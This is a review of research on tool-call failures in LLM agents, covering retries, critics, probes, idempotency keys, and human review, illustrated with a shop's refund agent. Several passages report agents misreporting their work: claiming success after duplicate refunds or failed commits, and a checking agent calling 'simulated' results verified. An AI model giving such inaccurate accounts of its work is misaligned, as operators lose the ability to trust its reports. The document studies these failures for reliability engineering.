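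For open models, the position of the error message also matters. *Same Error, Different Recovery* tested 13 models of 3 to 70 billion parameters. When a temporary error appeared only in the tool's result, five of six mid-sized models repeated the call in at most 37% of cases, although repeating it was the right response. The paper's remedy leaves the failed call in the history and adds a user message that restates the error and advises the model to retry, correct the call or stop. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, this raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models of 32 to 70 billion. It made no measurable difference on a second benchmark that included silently corrupted data. Because the advice named the right action, the gains show that the models followed instructions, not that they had learned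 to diagnose errors.

### The arithmetic of retries

Suppose 8% of calls fail visibly and 5% are silently wrong, for a total failure rate of 13%. If the software retries the visible failures and a quarter of the retries fail again, visible failures fall to 2% and total failures to 7%. Silent failures stay at 5% because nothing triggers a retry, but their share of all failures rises from 38% to 71%.

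This assumes that every repaired call is right. Let $v$ be the share of visible failures, $s$ the share of silent errors, $f$ the chance that a retry fails visibly again, and $g$ the chance that it passes the checks with a wrong value. After $m$ retries the total failure rate is

$$F_m = v f^m + s + v g\,\frac{1-f^m}{1-f}$$

The last term represents the silent errors that the retry loop adds. The table compares a loop that adds none with one in which 15% of retries are silently wrong.

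| Retries allowed | Visible failures | Silent errors, $g=0$ | Total, $g=0$ | Silent errors, $g=15\%$ | Total, $g=15\%$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0% | 5.0% | 13.0% | 5.0% | 13.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.0% | 7.0% | 6.2% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 0.5% | 5.0% | 5.5% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 5.1% | 6.6% | 6.7% |

Most of the benefit comes from the first retry. Later retries probably help even less than the table indicates, since a call that has already failed twice is likely to be hard for the model. A missing amount, for example, can raise $g$. If the customer never gave one, the validator's error message may lead the model to invent a number, which would be worse for the shop than the original error.

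The assumption that a quarter of retries fail is fairly cautious for frontier models. In Xu and Wu's tests, agents failed to recover from faults in their own calls in 1% to 21% of cases, though they could make up to eight more calls.

### A second model as critic

To reduce the silent 5%, the shop needs a check that uses more than the schema, such as a second model that reads the conversation and looks for mistakes. Hamad, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ToolCritic*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to do this. The critic reads each response before the user sees it. If it finds a mistake, it explains the problem, and the main model can revise the response once.

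Hamad and colleagues trained the critic on 1,800 conversations, each with one mistake inserted by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and on an equal number of correct ones. There were eight types of mistake, such as calling a tool before the user has given all the details, or telling the user that a booking exists when the agent never made one. The critic caught about 90% of artificial mistakes of the same kind, and about 80% of its warnings were right. The most common false alarm was that the agent was hesitating to call a tool.

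They then tested it on real mistakes. The table shows the share of conversations in which Claude 3 Sonnet made all the necessary calls and no unnecessary ones that changed anything.

| Feedback | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 14.2% |
| The model reviews its own response | 16.6% |
| The critic names only the type of error | 20.0% |
| The critic explains the error | 27.9% |

The explanation accounted for more than half of the gain. A message that only reports a wrong argument doesn't identify which one, while "the customer asked for 40 euros, not 400" includes the correct value. Mistral Large 2 improved less, from 7.4% to 10.6%. Llama 3.1 70B's average nearly doubled, but its two test runs differed so much that the gain may be noise.

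These models are old, and most conversations failed even with the critic. The critic also adds a model call to every turn, and Hamad and colleagues designed it only for the 40 tools in its training data. Anyone who adds a tool would probably need to retrain the critic.

### Probes of a model's internal activations

*The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* looked for signs of error inside the model that writes the call. Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. The researchers recorded the activations at the last token of each call and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to distinguish right calls from wrong ones. The probe takes little compute because it needs no second language model, and it can flag a value that has the right type but is wrong.

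The researchers recorded calls from 18 open models on 750 requests each from the Berkeley leaderboard, and excluded the least accurate models from the main analysis. For most of the rest, the probe scored a wrong call higher than a right one more than 80% of the time. It worked better on larger models and when reading the middle to late layers. Probes trained on some types of error also detected other types, so they probably pick up a general sign of a bad call.

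However, false alarms are a serious obstacle. At a threshold that caught 90% of errors, the probes also flagged about 34% of correct calls for 70-billion-parameter models and 50% to 60% for 8-billion-parameter ones. If 50 of a shop's 1,000 refund calls are wrong, a probe on a 70-billion-parameter model would catch 45 of them and flag 323 correct ones, about seven false alarms for every error caught. That might be acceptable if a flag triggers a quick automatic check, but not if it blocks the refund. Developers also need access to the model's activations, which rules out closed models. None of the tests involved a long conversation.

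### Checking the call against the real environment

A third kind of check tests whether a call's assumptions are true. Before `create_refund` runs, for example, the shop's software could check that order A-1024 exists, belongs to this customer and hasn't already been fully refunded. *StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of check to coding agents. Its program works out what a command assumes, such as that a file exists or that a package contains a certain function, and checks this in the agent's workspace without running the command. If the program can't tell whether an assumption is true, it lets the command through.

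On 2,508 commands from four coding agents, StateMirror caught 72% of the commands with false assumptions, and 94% of its warnings were right. It raised 64 false alarms on 1,107 valid commands. A typical check took 1.5 milliseconds. The best of three general-purpose language models, given a summary of the workspace, caught 53%, and 69% of its warnings were right. It took about 18 seconds.

More than half of these test commands were faulty, which makes it easier for a detector to achieve high precision. Shan and colleagues also ran StateMirror on 3,829 live commands. It gave 50 warnings, and 46 of those commands then failed, which suggests that the high precision isn't just a product of the test set.

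Agents fixed 95 of 100 faulty commands when they received only the warning. In 79 tasks where StateMirror blocked such commands, the agents used 11.8% fewer tokens and 15.8% less time, but they solved 48 tasks, the same number as without blocking. A command that refers to a missing file fails anyway, and the agent can usually work out why, so the check mainly saves the time and tokens needed to recover. In an earlier set of trajectories, a recovery took a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens.

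A shop could gain more from this method than a coding agent does, because a refund to the wrong customer doesn't produce an error message. Such a check would catch the invented order number but not the 400 euros, because that mistake is visible only in the conversation. Catching the wrong amount requires a critic or a question to the customer.

### Recovering from errors in long tasks

Agents recover from most single failures. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (Bechard, Marquez Ayala and colleagues, 2026) analyses the errors that Claude Sonnet 4.6 made on 330 tasks in ServiceNow, a platform for running companies' IT services. The agent sent almost all its requests from a command line rather than through ready-made tools, and solved 73.6% of the tasks. Its error rates were similar in the tasks it solved and the tasks it failed, so Bechard and colleagues conclude that unreliable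 calls did not cause the failures. Some failed runs ended almost immediately, while others continued for more than 30 calls without making progress.

Shan and colleagues' data are consistent with this. In their older set of trajectories, the error rate per command was 8.2% in failed runs and 6.2% in successful ones. The gap was much larger when counted by run, with 46.6% of failed runs and 32.3% of successful ones containing at least one command with a false assumption, but the failed runs were about twice as long and so had more chances to include one.

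Long tasks tend to fail because of mistaken beliefs that never trigger an error message. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems back to the first mistake that led to the failure. Only eight began with a fault in a tool or an outside system. The most common origins were a bad decision despite adequate information (40 runs) and an invented fact, result or placeholder (25 runs). Where they compared positions within runs, this first mistake came a median of 18% of the way through.

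In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In one case, a checking agent noted that some distances were "simulated" and then reported the results as verified. The agents responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually with a retry or a new plan, but never fully removed the mistake. This is partly because the study included only failed runs, and a run in which the agent fully corrected its mistake would probably have succeeded.

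They also assessed which controls could have observed the mistake and acted on it:

| Control | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| Goals and limits fixed at the start of the task | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment before acting | 43% |
| A rule that stops runs without progress | 40% |
| A record of where each stored fact came from | 38% |

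Restoring the agent to its state just before the mistake would have been enough in 35 runs. In most of the other runs, the plan or the instructions were already faulty, so the agent would have repeated the mistake.

These percentages are probably too optimistic. Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model read the runs and label which controls would have helped, but they didn't test any of the controls or have people check the labels. The independent judge ranked highest, but actual judges, including ToolCritic and the three models in Shan and colleagues' comparison, have done much less well. The runs also covered only questions and programming tasks in isolated test systems, so none changed an outside system.

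Even so, the two studies are consistent. A repair loop starts when a tool reports an error, and agents are good at responding to reported errors. But if the refund agent picks the wrong one of a customer's two orders, every later call may succeed, so the loop never starts. The shop can check for this mistake by, for example, having the agent confirm the order with the customer before issuing a refund.

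### Timeouts and double refunds

A timeout means that no reply arrived in time. The shop may never have received the refund request, or it may have paid the refund and the reply was lost. If the agent or its software sends the request again, the shop will pay another 40 euros in the second case. In Foojay's *Your Agent's Tool Calls Will Run Twice* (2026), an engineer who builds agents at Amazon Advertising ranks repeated calls as the failures that have taken the most time, ahead of wrong answers from the model.

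*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested agents on six simulated services, including billing, email and social media, and made one request in a task go wrong. A hidden record counted how many times each action took place. Results were worst when the software automatically repeated failed requests up to three times without involving the model. The share of tasks in which every action happened exactly once then fell from 72% to 50%. Many programs that connect to web services repeat requests like this by default.

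After a timeout, better models usually check whether the action took place before they repeat it. When the action was complete and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5% of cases, compared with 18% for two weaker ones. But checking doesn't help if the first request is still in progress. For example, an agent issuing a refund finds no record of it and sends a second request, and then both go through. The strongest models duplicated the action in 56% of these cases.

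Li proves that no agent can solve this problem without a known limit on the delay. Suppose an agent always completes a refund within time $T$ when the first request never arrives, which requires sending the request again. Now suppose the first request goes through, but slowly, and a payment takes a further time $\lambda$ to show up in the records. If the delay is longer than $T+\lambda$, the agent sees the same things as it would if the first request had never arrived, so it sends the request again and the customer gets two refunds.

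An idempotency key prevents a repeated request from paying the same refund twice. The key is a label for one intended action, and the software sends the same key each time it makes the request. When the shop's server receives a refund request, it looks up the key. If the key is new, the server reserves it and pays the refund. If the server has already paid a refund under that key, it returns the stored result without paying again. The agent can then repeat the request until it gets an answer, whether or not the first one succeeded.

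In Li's main setup, only a few actions accepted such keys. In a second version, every action that needed a key accepted one. The table shows how often four models, from Claude Opus 5.5 to Microsoft's smaller MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, duplicated an action.

| What happened to the first request | Keys on a few actions | Keys on every action that needs one |
|---|---|---|
| Completed, but the reply got lost | 9% | 4% |
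| Completed, but the server reported an error | 21% | 6% |
| Completed 90 seconds later | 61% | 9% |
| Completed for half of a batch | 25% | 0% |
| Arrived twice, with no error | 74% | 7% |

The agents used the keys without any special instruction. When software also attached keys automatically and checked before each retry, 99% of the tasks had no duplicates or missing actions. Waiting before checking also works, but only if the delay has a short, known limit. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, waiting two minutes gave 99% success. With delays of between 40 seconds and two hours, waiting an hour gave 84%, compared with 92% for keys alone.

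The remaining duplicates came from missing or changed keys. In the tests with slow requests, agents repeated 432 requests with the original key and never caused a duplicate. In 56 other cases the first request had no key, and 68% of these led to a duplicate. In two cases the agent made up a new key for the retry, and both caused a duplicate.

How the software constructs the key therefore matters. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates it from the agent, the action, the arguments and a rounded timestamp. If the software recalculates the key for a retry, it may get a different one because the timestamp has changed. Wang, Wen and colleagues point out that the model may also have rewritten the call. If it adds "damaged" as the reason for the refund, the new arguments produce a different key. Rounding the timestamp can also cause the opposite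 error. Two separate refunds of 40 euros on the same order within a few minutes could get the same key, and the customer would receive only one.

The Foojay article proposes giving each planned step its own identifier, including it in the key and keeping it through every retry, so the software can tell a retry from a second refund that the customer requested. Because the key also depends on the arguments, the software should store the original request and resend it unchanged instead of asking the model to rewrite it.

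If a service doesn't accept keys, the software has to check for the earlier refund before it sends another, though a slow request can still finish after the check and cause a duplicate. If the software can't check, the agent should stop and ask. In Li's tests, duplicates were less common for actions that agents couldn't look up (13%) than for those they could (about 30%), because the agents mostly referred the ones they couldn't look up to a simulated human operator.

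The agent's report won't reveal a double refund. In 90% of the cases with a duplicate, the agent reported that it had completed the task. A success test can miss the duplicate too. In 200 tasks that each asked for one record, Bechard and colleagues found two runs that created an extra one. Their test passed one of those runs because it checked only that a matching record existed. To find double refunds, the shop has to count the payments in its own accounts.

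## What operators of deployed agents report

Most companies that use agents for real work manage unreliability by limiting what the agent can do and having people check the results. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) describe these practices in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses from people who build agents. Their main results cover the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot phase.

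Reliability was the main difficulty. When asked for their top development priority, 38% of respondents chose core technical performance (reliability, robustness and the ability to handle more users), 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance.

### Step limits, restricted interfaces and approvals

Among 60 deployed agents, 68% ran at most about ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams fixed the order of the work in advance. One agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews the medical need, then identifies risks. It decides how to do each task but not which comes next. A shop's agent built this way couldn't call `create_refund` before `find_order`, because the developer would have done that part of the planning.

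In a rough calculation that assumes independent mistakes, an agent that gets 95% of its steps right completes only 36% of 20-step cases on its own. If an employee checks each block of five steps and repairs 90% of the faulty ones, the completion rate rises to 91%. If the employee repairs only half of them, it rises to 62%.

By the same arithmetic, a single check at the end that repairs nine in ten faulty cases would leave 94% of cases correct, slightly more than four checks along the way. But this assumes that an employee can correct errors across 20 steps as reliably as across five, and that none of the 20 did something irreversible, such as sending money to a stranger. If either assumption fails, checking along the way is worth the interruptions.

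Other teams restricted what the agent could access. One agent that investigates outages can only read from the live system, and it writes a report for an engineer to act on. Some agents work in an isolated copy, where software checks their changes before they reach the live system. Another team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it. In the shop, those permissions would block a refund on somebody else's order, but not a refund of 400 euros instead of 40 on the customer's own order. An employee who reads the conversation before approving the payment could catch that error.

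These measures reduce the harm from the model's mistakes without making it more accurate, and they use up some of the time the agent was meant to save. Many companies can accept this. About two thirds of the deployed agents were allowed minutes or longer to respond, and about half served the company's own employees, who can spot an error before it reaches a customer.

The survey can't show that step limits make agents succeed. It covers only systems that reached a pilot or production, and the agents that companies abandoned may have had the same limits. Respondents described their own systems, with no outside audit, and many came from the researchers' professional networks. Some limits may reflect short tasks or the need for a quick reply more than distrust of the model.

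The figures are also a year old. Interviewed teams reported using Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, and newer models have since overtaken all three. Pan and colleagues advise against reading the percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

### Failures on GitHub and in research papers

Developers who run agents often report problems on GitHub, a site for sharing code and tracking bugs. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) extracted 1,196 failures from 467 bug reports and proposed code changes in 229 GitHub projects, and compared them with 397 failures from research papers.

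| Type of failure | GitHub | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| External service or tool fails | 26.3% | 2.8% |
| Agent misuses a tool | 14.9% | 2.8% |
| Input has the wrong format | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Agent misinterprets what it perceives | 1.0% | 8.6% |
| Agent plans badly | 0.7% | 8.1% |

They attributed 51.7% of the GitHub failures to the agent, 47.5% to something outside it, and the rest to both. The largest group, 771 failures, arose while an agent was carrying out an action such as a tool call, and 61% of these came from outside the agent. A failed tool call is therefore weak evidence that the model made a mistake. For example, a better model won't prevent `find_order` from failing when the shop's server is down.

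External failures and agent failures also need different repairs. Li, Bahsoon and Chen inspected 50 failures from the largest group and found a visible fix for 17. Of those 17, developers had fixed all ten external failures outside the agent and four of the seven agent failures in the agent.

These percentages don't show how often each failure happens in practice, because a broken service produces an error that a developer can report and fix, while a bad plan may just look like a poor answer. Research benchmarks have the opposite bias, because many use simulated tools that never go down. So the 0.7% for planning doesn't contradict the planning failures measured in controlled tests. The GitHub searches also ended in August 2025, before the current models came out.

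### Calls that change on the way to the operating system

A call that the model wrote correctly can still be wrong by the time it runs. Coding agents send many of their commands through a shell, the program that interprets typed commands. The software that runs the agent may first wrap the command in other text, and then the shell, the operating system and the receiving program each process it. Any of them can drop a quotation mark or a backslash. For example, `console.log("test")`, which prints the word "test", can arrive as `console.log(test)`, which looks for a variable named `test`.

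Yang, Li and colleagues measured this in *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026), using 47,828 shell calls from 261 working sessions. The calls came from six developers at one company who used two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, on Windows. To avoid running old commands again, the researchers replaced the receiving program with one that only recorded what reached it.

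About a quarter of the calls (11,982) contained text at risk of alteration, such as embedded code, escape sequences or very long passages. Of these, 1,199 arrived changed, which is 10.0% of the at-risk calls and 2.5% of all calls. For Claude Code's Bash tool, which runs shell commands, 12.0% of the at-risk calls arrived changed.

In 663 calls that ran without a repair, the software had merged pairs of backslashes, and in 535 of them (80.7%) the wrong action ran with no sign of a problem. A validator would have accepted these calls, because it checks the command before the change and only requires it to be a string. OpenRouter's error rate counts schema errors, so it would miss these calls too. A person who approves each command would also miss the change, because they see the correct version.

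When a changed call failed, the error message made it look like the model's mistake. Of 426 errors in which Bash or Python couldn't parse a command, the path caused 306 and the model caused 84. The other 36 arose in another program that the command had started. In 144 of the 306 cases, the agent didn't recover by retrying.

In a controlled test, thirteen models had to save a code change with a message that contained quotation marks. All of them wrote the command correctly, but the software passed it to PowerShell, a Windows shell, in a way known to alter such text. Only one of 39 runs saved the intended message, and in 19 runs the agent wrongly reported success.

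The 10.0% applies to one company's Windows computers, and it could be much lower elsewhere. For two outside developers on Windows, 5 of 605 and 2 of 52 at-risk calls changed, respectively. On Linux, none of another 161,214 Codex calls changed, because Codex passes the whole command to the shell as a single argument. Some commands did change when Linux agents typed them into an interactive shell.

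Developers can prevent most of this by putting the command in a file or encoding it, so that nothing on the way reinterprets it. Yang and colleagues built a tool that does this and refuses any command it can't deliver intact. It recovered 79.2% of the benchmark failures that involved a changed call. They use the tool in a commercial product, so they have an interest in the result. A refund tool that receives its arguments as JSON is less exposed to the problem. Of four MCP servers that passed JSON values to their own software, three left all 20 test inputs unchanged.

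### Tools that return incomplete results

A valid tool call can still return a misleading answer. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited part of ToolUniverse, which connects agents to scientific databases and software. They looked for calls that appeared to succeed but returned incomplete or ambiguous information without warning the agent or user. They confirmed 91 such failures in 198 test cases on 15 resources, which agents reach through 104 tools.

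Most of the failures began before the agent read anything. The resource's own programming interface caused 52 of them, and ToolUniverse's wrapper around that interface caused 25. Missing data or fields were the most common problem (38 cases). One database returned an empty value for the organism that a biological model describes, although the database's website displays it. A tool for ClinVar, a database of genetic variants, left out the field that shows which submissions count towards a variant's overall classification.

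The shop would have this problem if `find_order` returned only a customer's ten most recent orders. The agent might tell the customer that an older order doesn't exist, or refund a newer order for a similar item. The arguments would pass the schema check, and so would the result, because a list of ten orders is valid.

Singh and colleagues built their 198 test cases around problems they already suspected from documentation and bug reports, so the 91 failures don't mean that scientific tools fail 46% of the time. Their agent also ran on a small model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which usually reported obvious failures such as a refused login but often didn't mention that a result might have been cut short. A stronger model might be more careful, but it can't notice a field that it has no reason to expect.

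In PlanBench-XL, agents passed on values from silently broken tools in 42.2% of cases, so relying on them to spot bad results is risky. It is better to fix the tool. `find_order` could return the total number of matching orders along with the list, so that an agent that sees "10 of 34" can keep looking. Singh and colleagues similarly recommend that tools disclose their limits in machine-readable form.

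### Valid calls that leave the database wrong

Because so many faults produce no error, an operator needs to check what an agent actually changed. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* (2026) gives the example of a hotel guest who asks for a quiet room. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty, and the guest finds out at check-in.

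ThinkingBox is Microsoft's test system for such cases. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) used it in *One Success Isn't Reliability* to run 507 business workflows 20 times each. The tasks cover retail, hotel bookings, car insurance, and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. As in τ-bench, a language model plays the customer and a program checks the final records. An attempt fails if a change is missing, wrong or unnecessary, and 30 tasks also have requirements for the agent's final message.

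The table gives each model's average success rate and its pass^20, the share of tasks it completed in all 20 attempts.

| Model | Average success | Success in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 have nearly the same average, but Opus 5 succeeded on every attempt at almost twice as many tasks. GPT-5.4 always succeeded on 128 tasks, always failed on 45, and gave mixed results on the other 334, about two thirds of the total. Opus 5's failures are concentrated in fewer tasks, so they are easier to manage if a company can identify the kinds of task involved and assign those to its staff.

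Retrying a task is a poor substitute for completing it consistently, because a real shop has only one database and a failed attempt may already have changed it. Qwen3.8-27B completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once in 20 attempts, but each attempt in the benchmark began with a fresh copy of the records.

Li, Ko and colleagues then sorted the failed attempts by their most prominent fault. On average across 14 models, 79.9% involved a tool problem that the agent didn't overcome, such as an error, an unmet condition or a failed search. In 10.3%, the agent made a change that went through but left the records wrong. Another 7.0% ended with an incomplete or contradictory reply, and in 2.9% the agent never attempted the required change. Because the analysis covers only failed attempts, it leaves out those in which the agent recovered from a tool error and succeeded. In other tests, agents recover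 from most tool errors.

Wrong changes seem to have become much rarer in newer models. They made up 27.8% of failures for o3-pro, a 2025 model, and 2.0% for Opus 5, or about 22% and 0.7% of all attempts. The Opus 5 figures are probably too low, because each failure was counted in only one category. If an agent failed to overcome an error and then also made a wrong change, the attempt may have counted only as a tool problem.

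A newer model can do worse at a particular job. With the same prompts and tools, GPT-6 Astra averaged 58.3%, seven points below GPT-5.4. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed found that new models broke workflows tuned to old ones, so they kept the old models running as well. An operator can check for such problems by repeating its own tests before each upgrade.

ThinkingBox leaves out some of the difficulties of real deployments. Its simulated customers cooperate and don't change their minds, and its records are synthetic. The version documented in Hugging Face's *ThinkingBox* also reports infrastructure failures separately, so a crashed server doesn't lower a model's score. That is the right way to compare models, but a shop's customers would still see the crash as a failure.

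### How much human review a target requires

If an agent can't reach the required reliability on its own, people have to check some of its work. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculate how much. In their method, developed at Scale AI, the agent finishes a case and states how confident it is. The company accepts the result if the confidence is above a threshold and otherwise sends the case to a person. The reliability of the whole system is then

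$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,a_h$$

where $c$ is the share of cases accepted without review, $a$ is the agent's accuracy on those cases, and $a_h$ is the share of reviewed cases that people get right.

How much human review an agent needs depends on how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose a shop wants 92% of refunds to be right, and its employees decide 98% of reviewed cases correctly. It can choose between two agents that are each right 80% of the time. Agent A is equally confident whether it is right or wrong, while Agent B is right in 90% of the cases where it is most confident.

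| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Accuracy on accepted cases | 80% | 90% |
| Cases that need review | 67% | 25% |
| Reliability with review | 92% | 92% |

For every 1,000 refunds, the shop would have to review about 670 with agent A and 250 with agent B.

Chatrath and colleagues found the same effect, though a smaller one, when they tested 16 systems on 750 clinical audits. In one type of case, the agent reads a patient's record and decides whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, humans had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

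A gain of three or four points requires so much review because the researchers wanted the threshold to reach the target on new cases too. By the formula, checking a random fifth of the cases would be enough for either model if reviewers are right 90% of the time, as the researchers assumed. But a threshold that just reaches the target on one set of cases may miss it on the next, so they chose the threshold on half of the cases and aimed for 81%, five points above the target. They then tested it on the other half, where even a cautious statistical estimate had to reach 76%.

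Aiming for 81% with random checks would require reviewing nearly half of the cases for either model. Using the model's confidence to choose which cases to review lowered that share by roughly 8 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and roughly 19 for Sonnet 5. A company with more test cases could use a smaller margin and review less.

The reviewers' accuracy also limits the accuracy of the whole system. The researchers assumed that reviewers were 90% accurate and didn't measure it. Because the accepted cases were never more than 90% accurate either, no threshold could raise the whole system above 90%. Real reviewers might do worse, since the threshold tends to send them the hardest cases.

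A shop that applied this method to refunds would have to hold each payment until the review was over. Because an agent may misread 40 euros as 400 with high confidence, the shop would also need a safeguard, such as sending every refund above a certain amount to an employee. Two of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed have experts check the low-confidence results and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. Without that sample, a company can't tell whether the accuracy it measured on test cases still holds for the cases nobody reviews.
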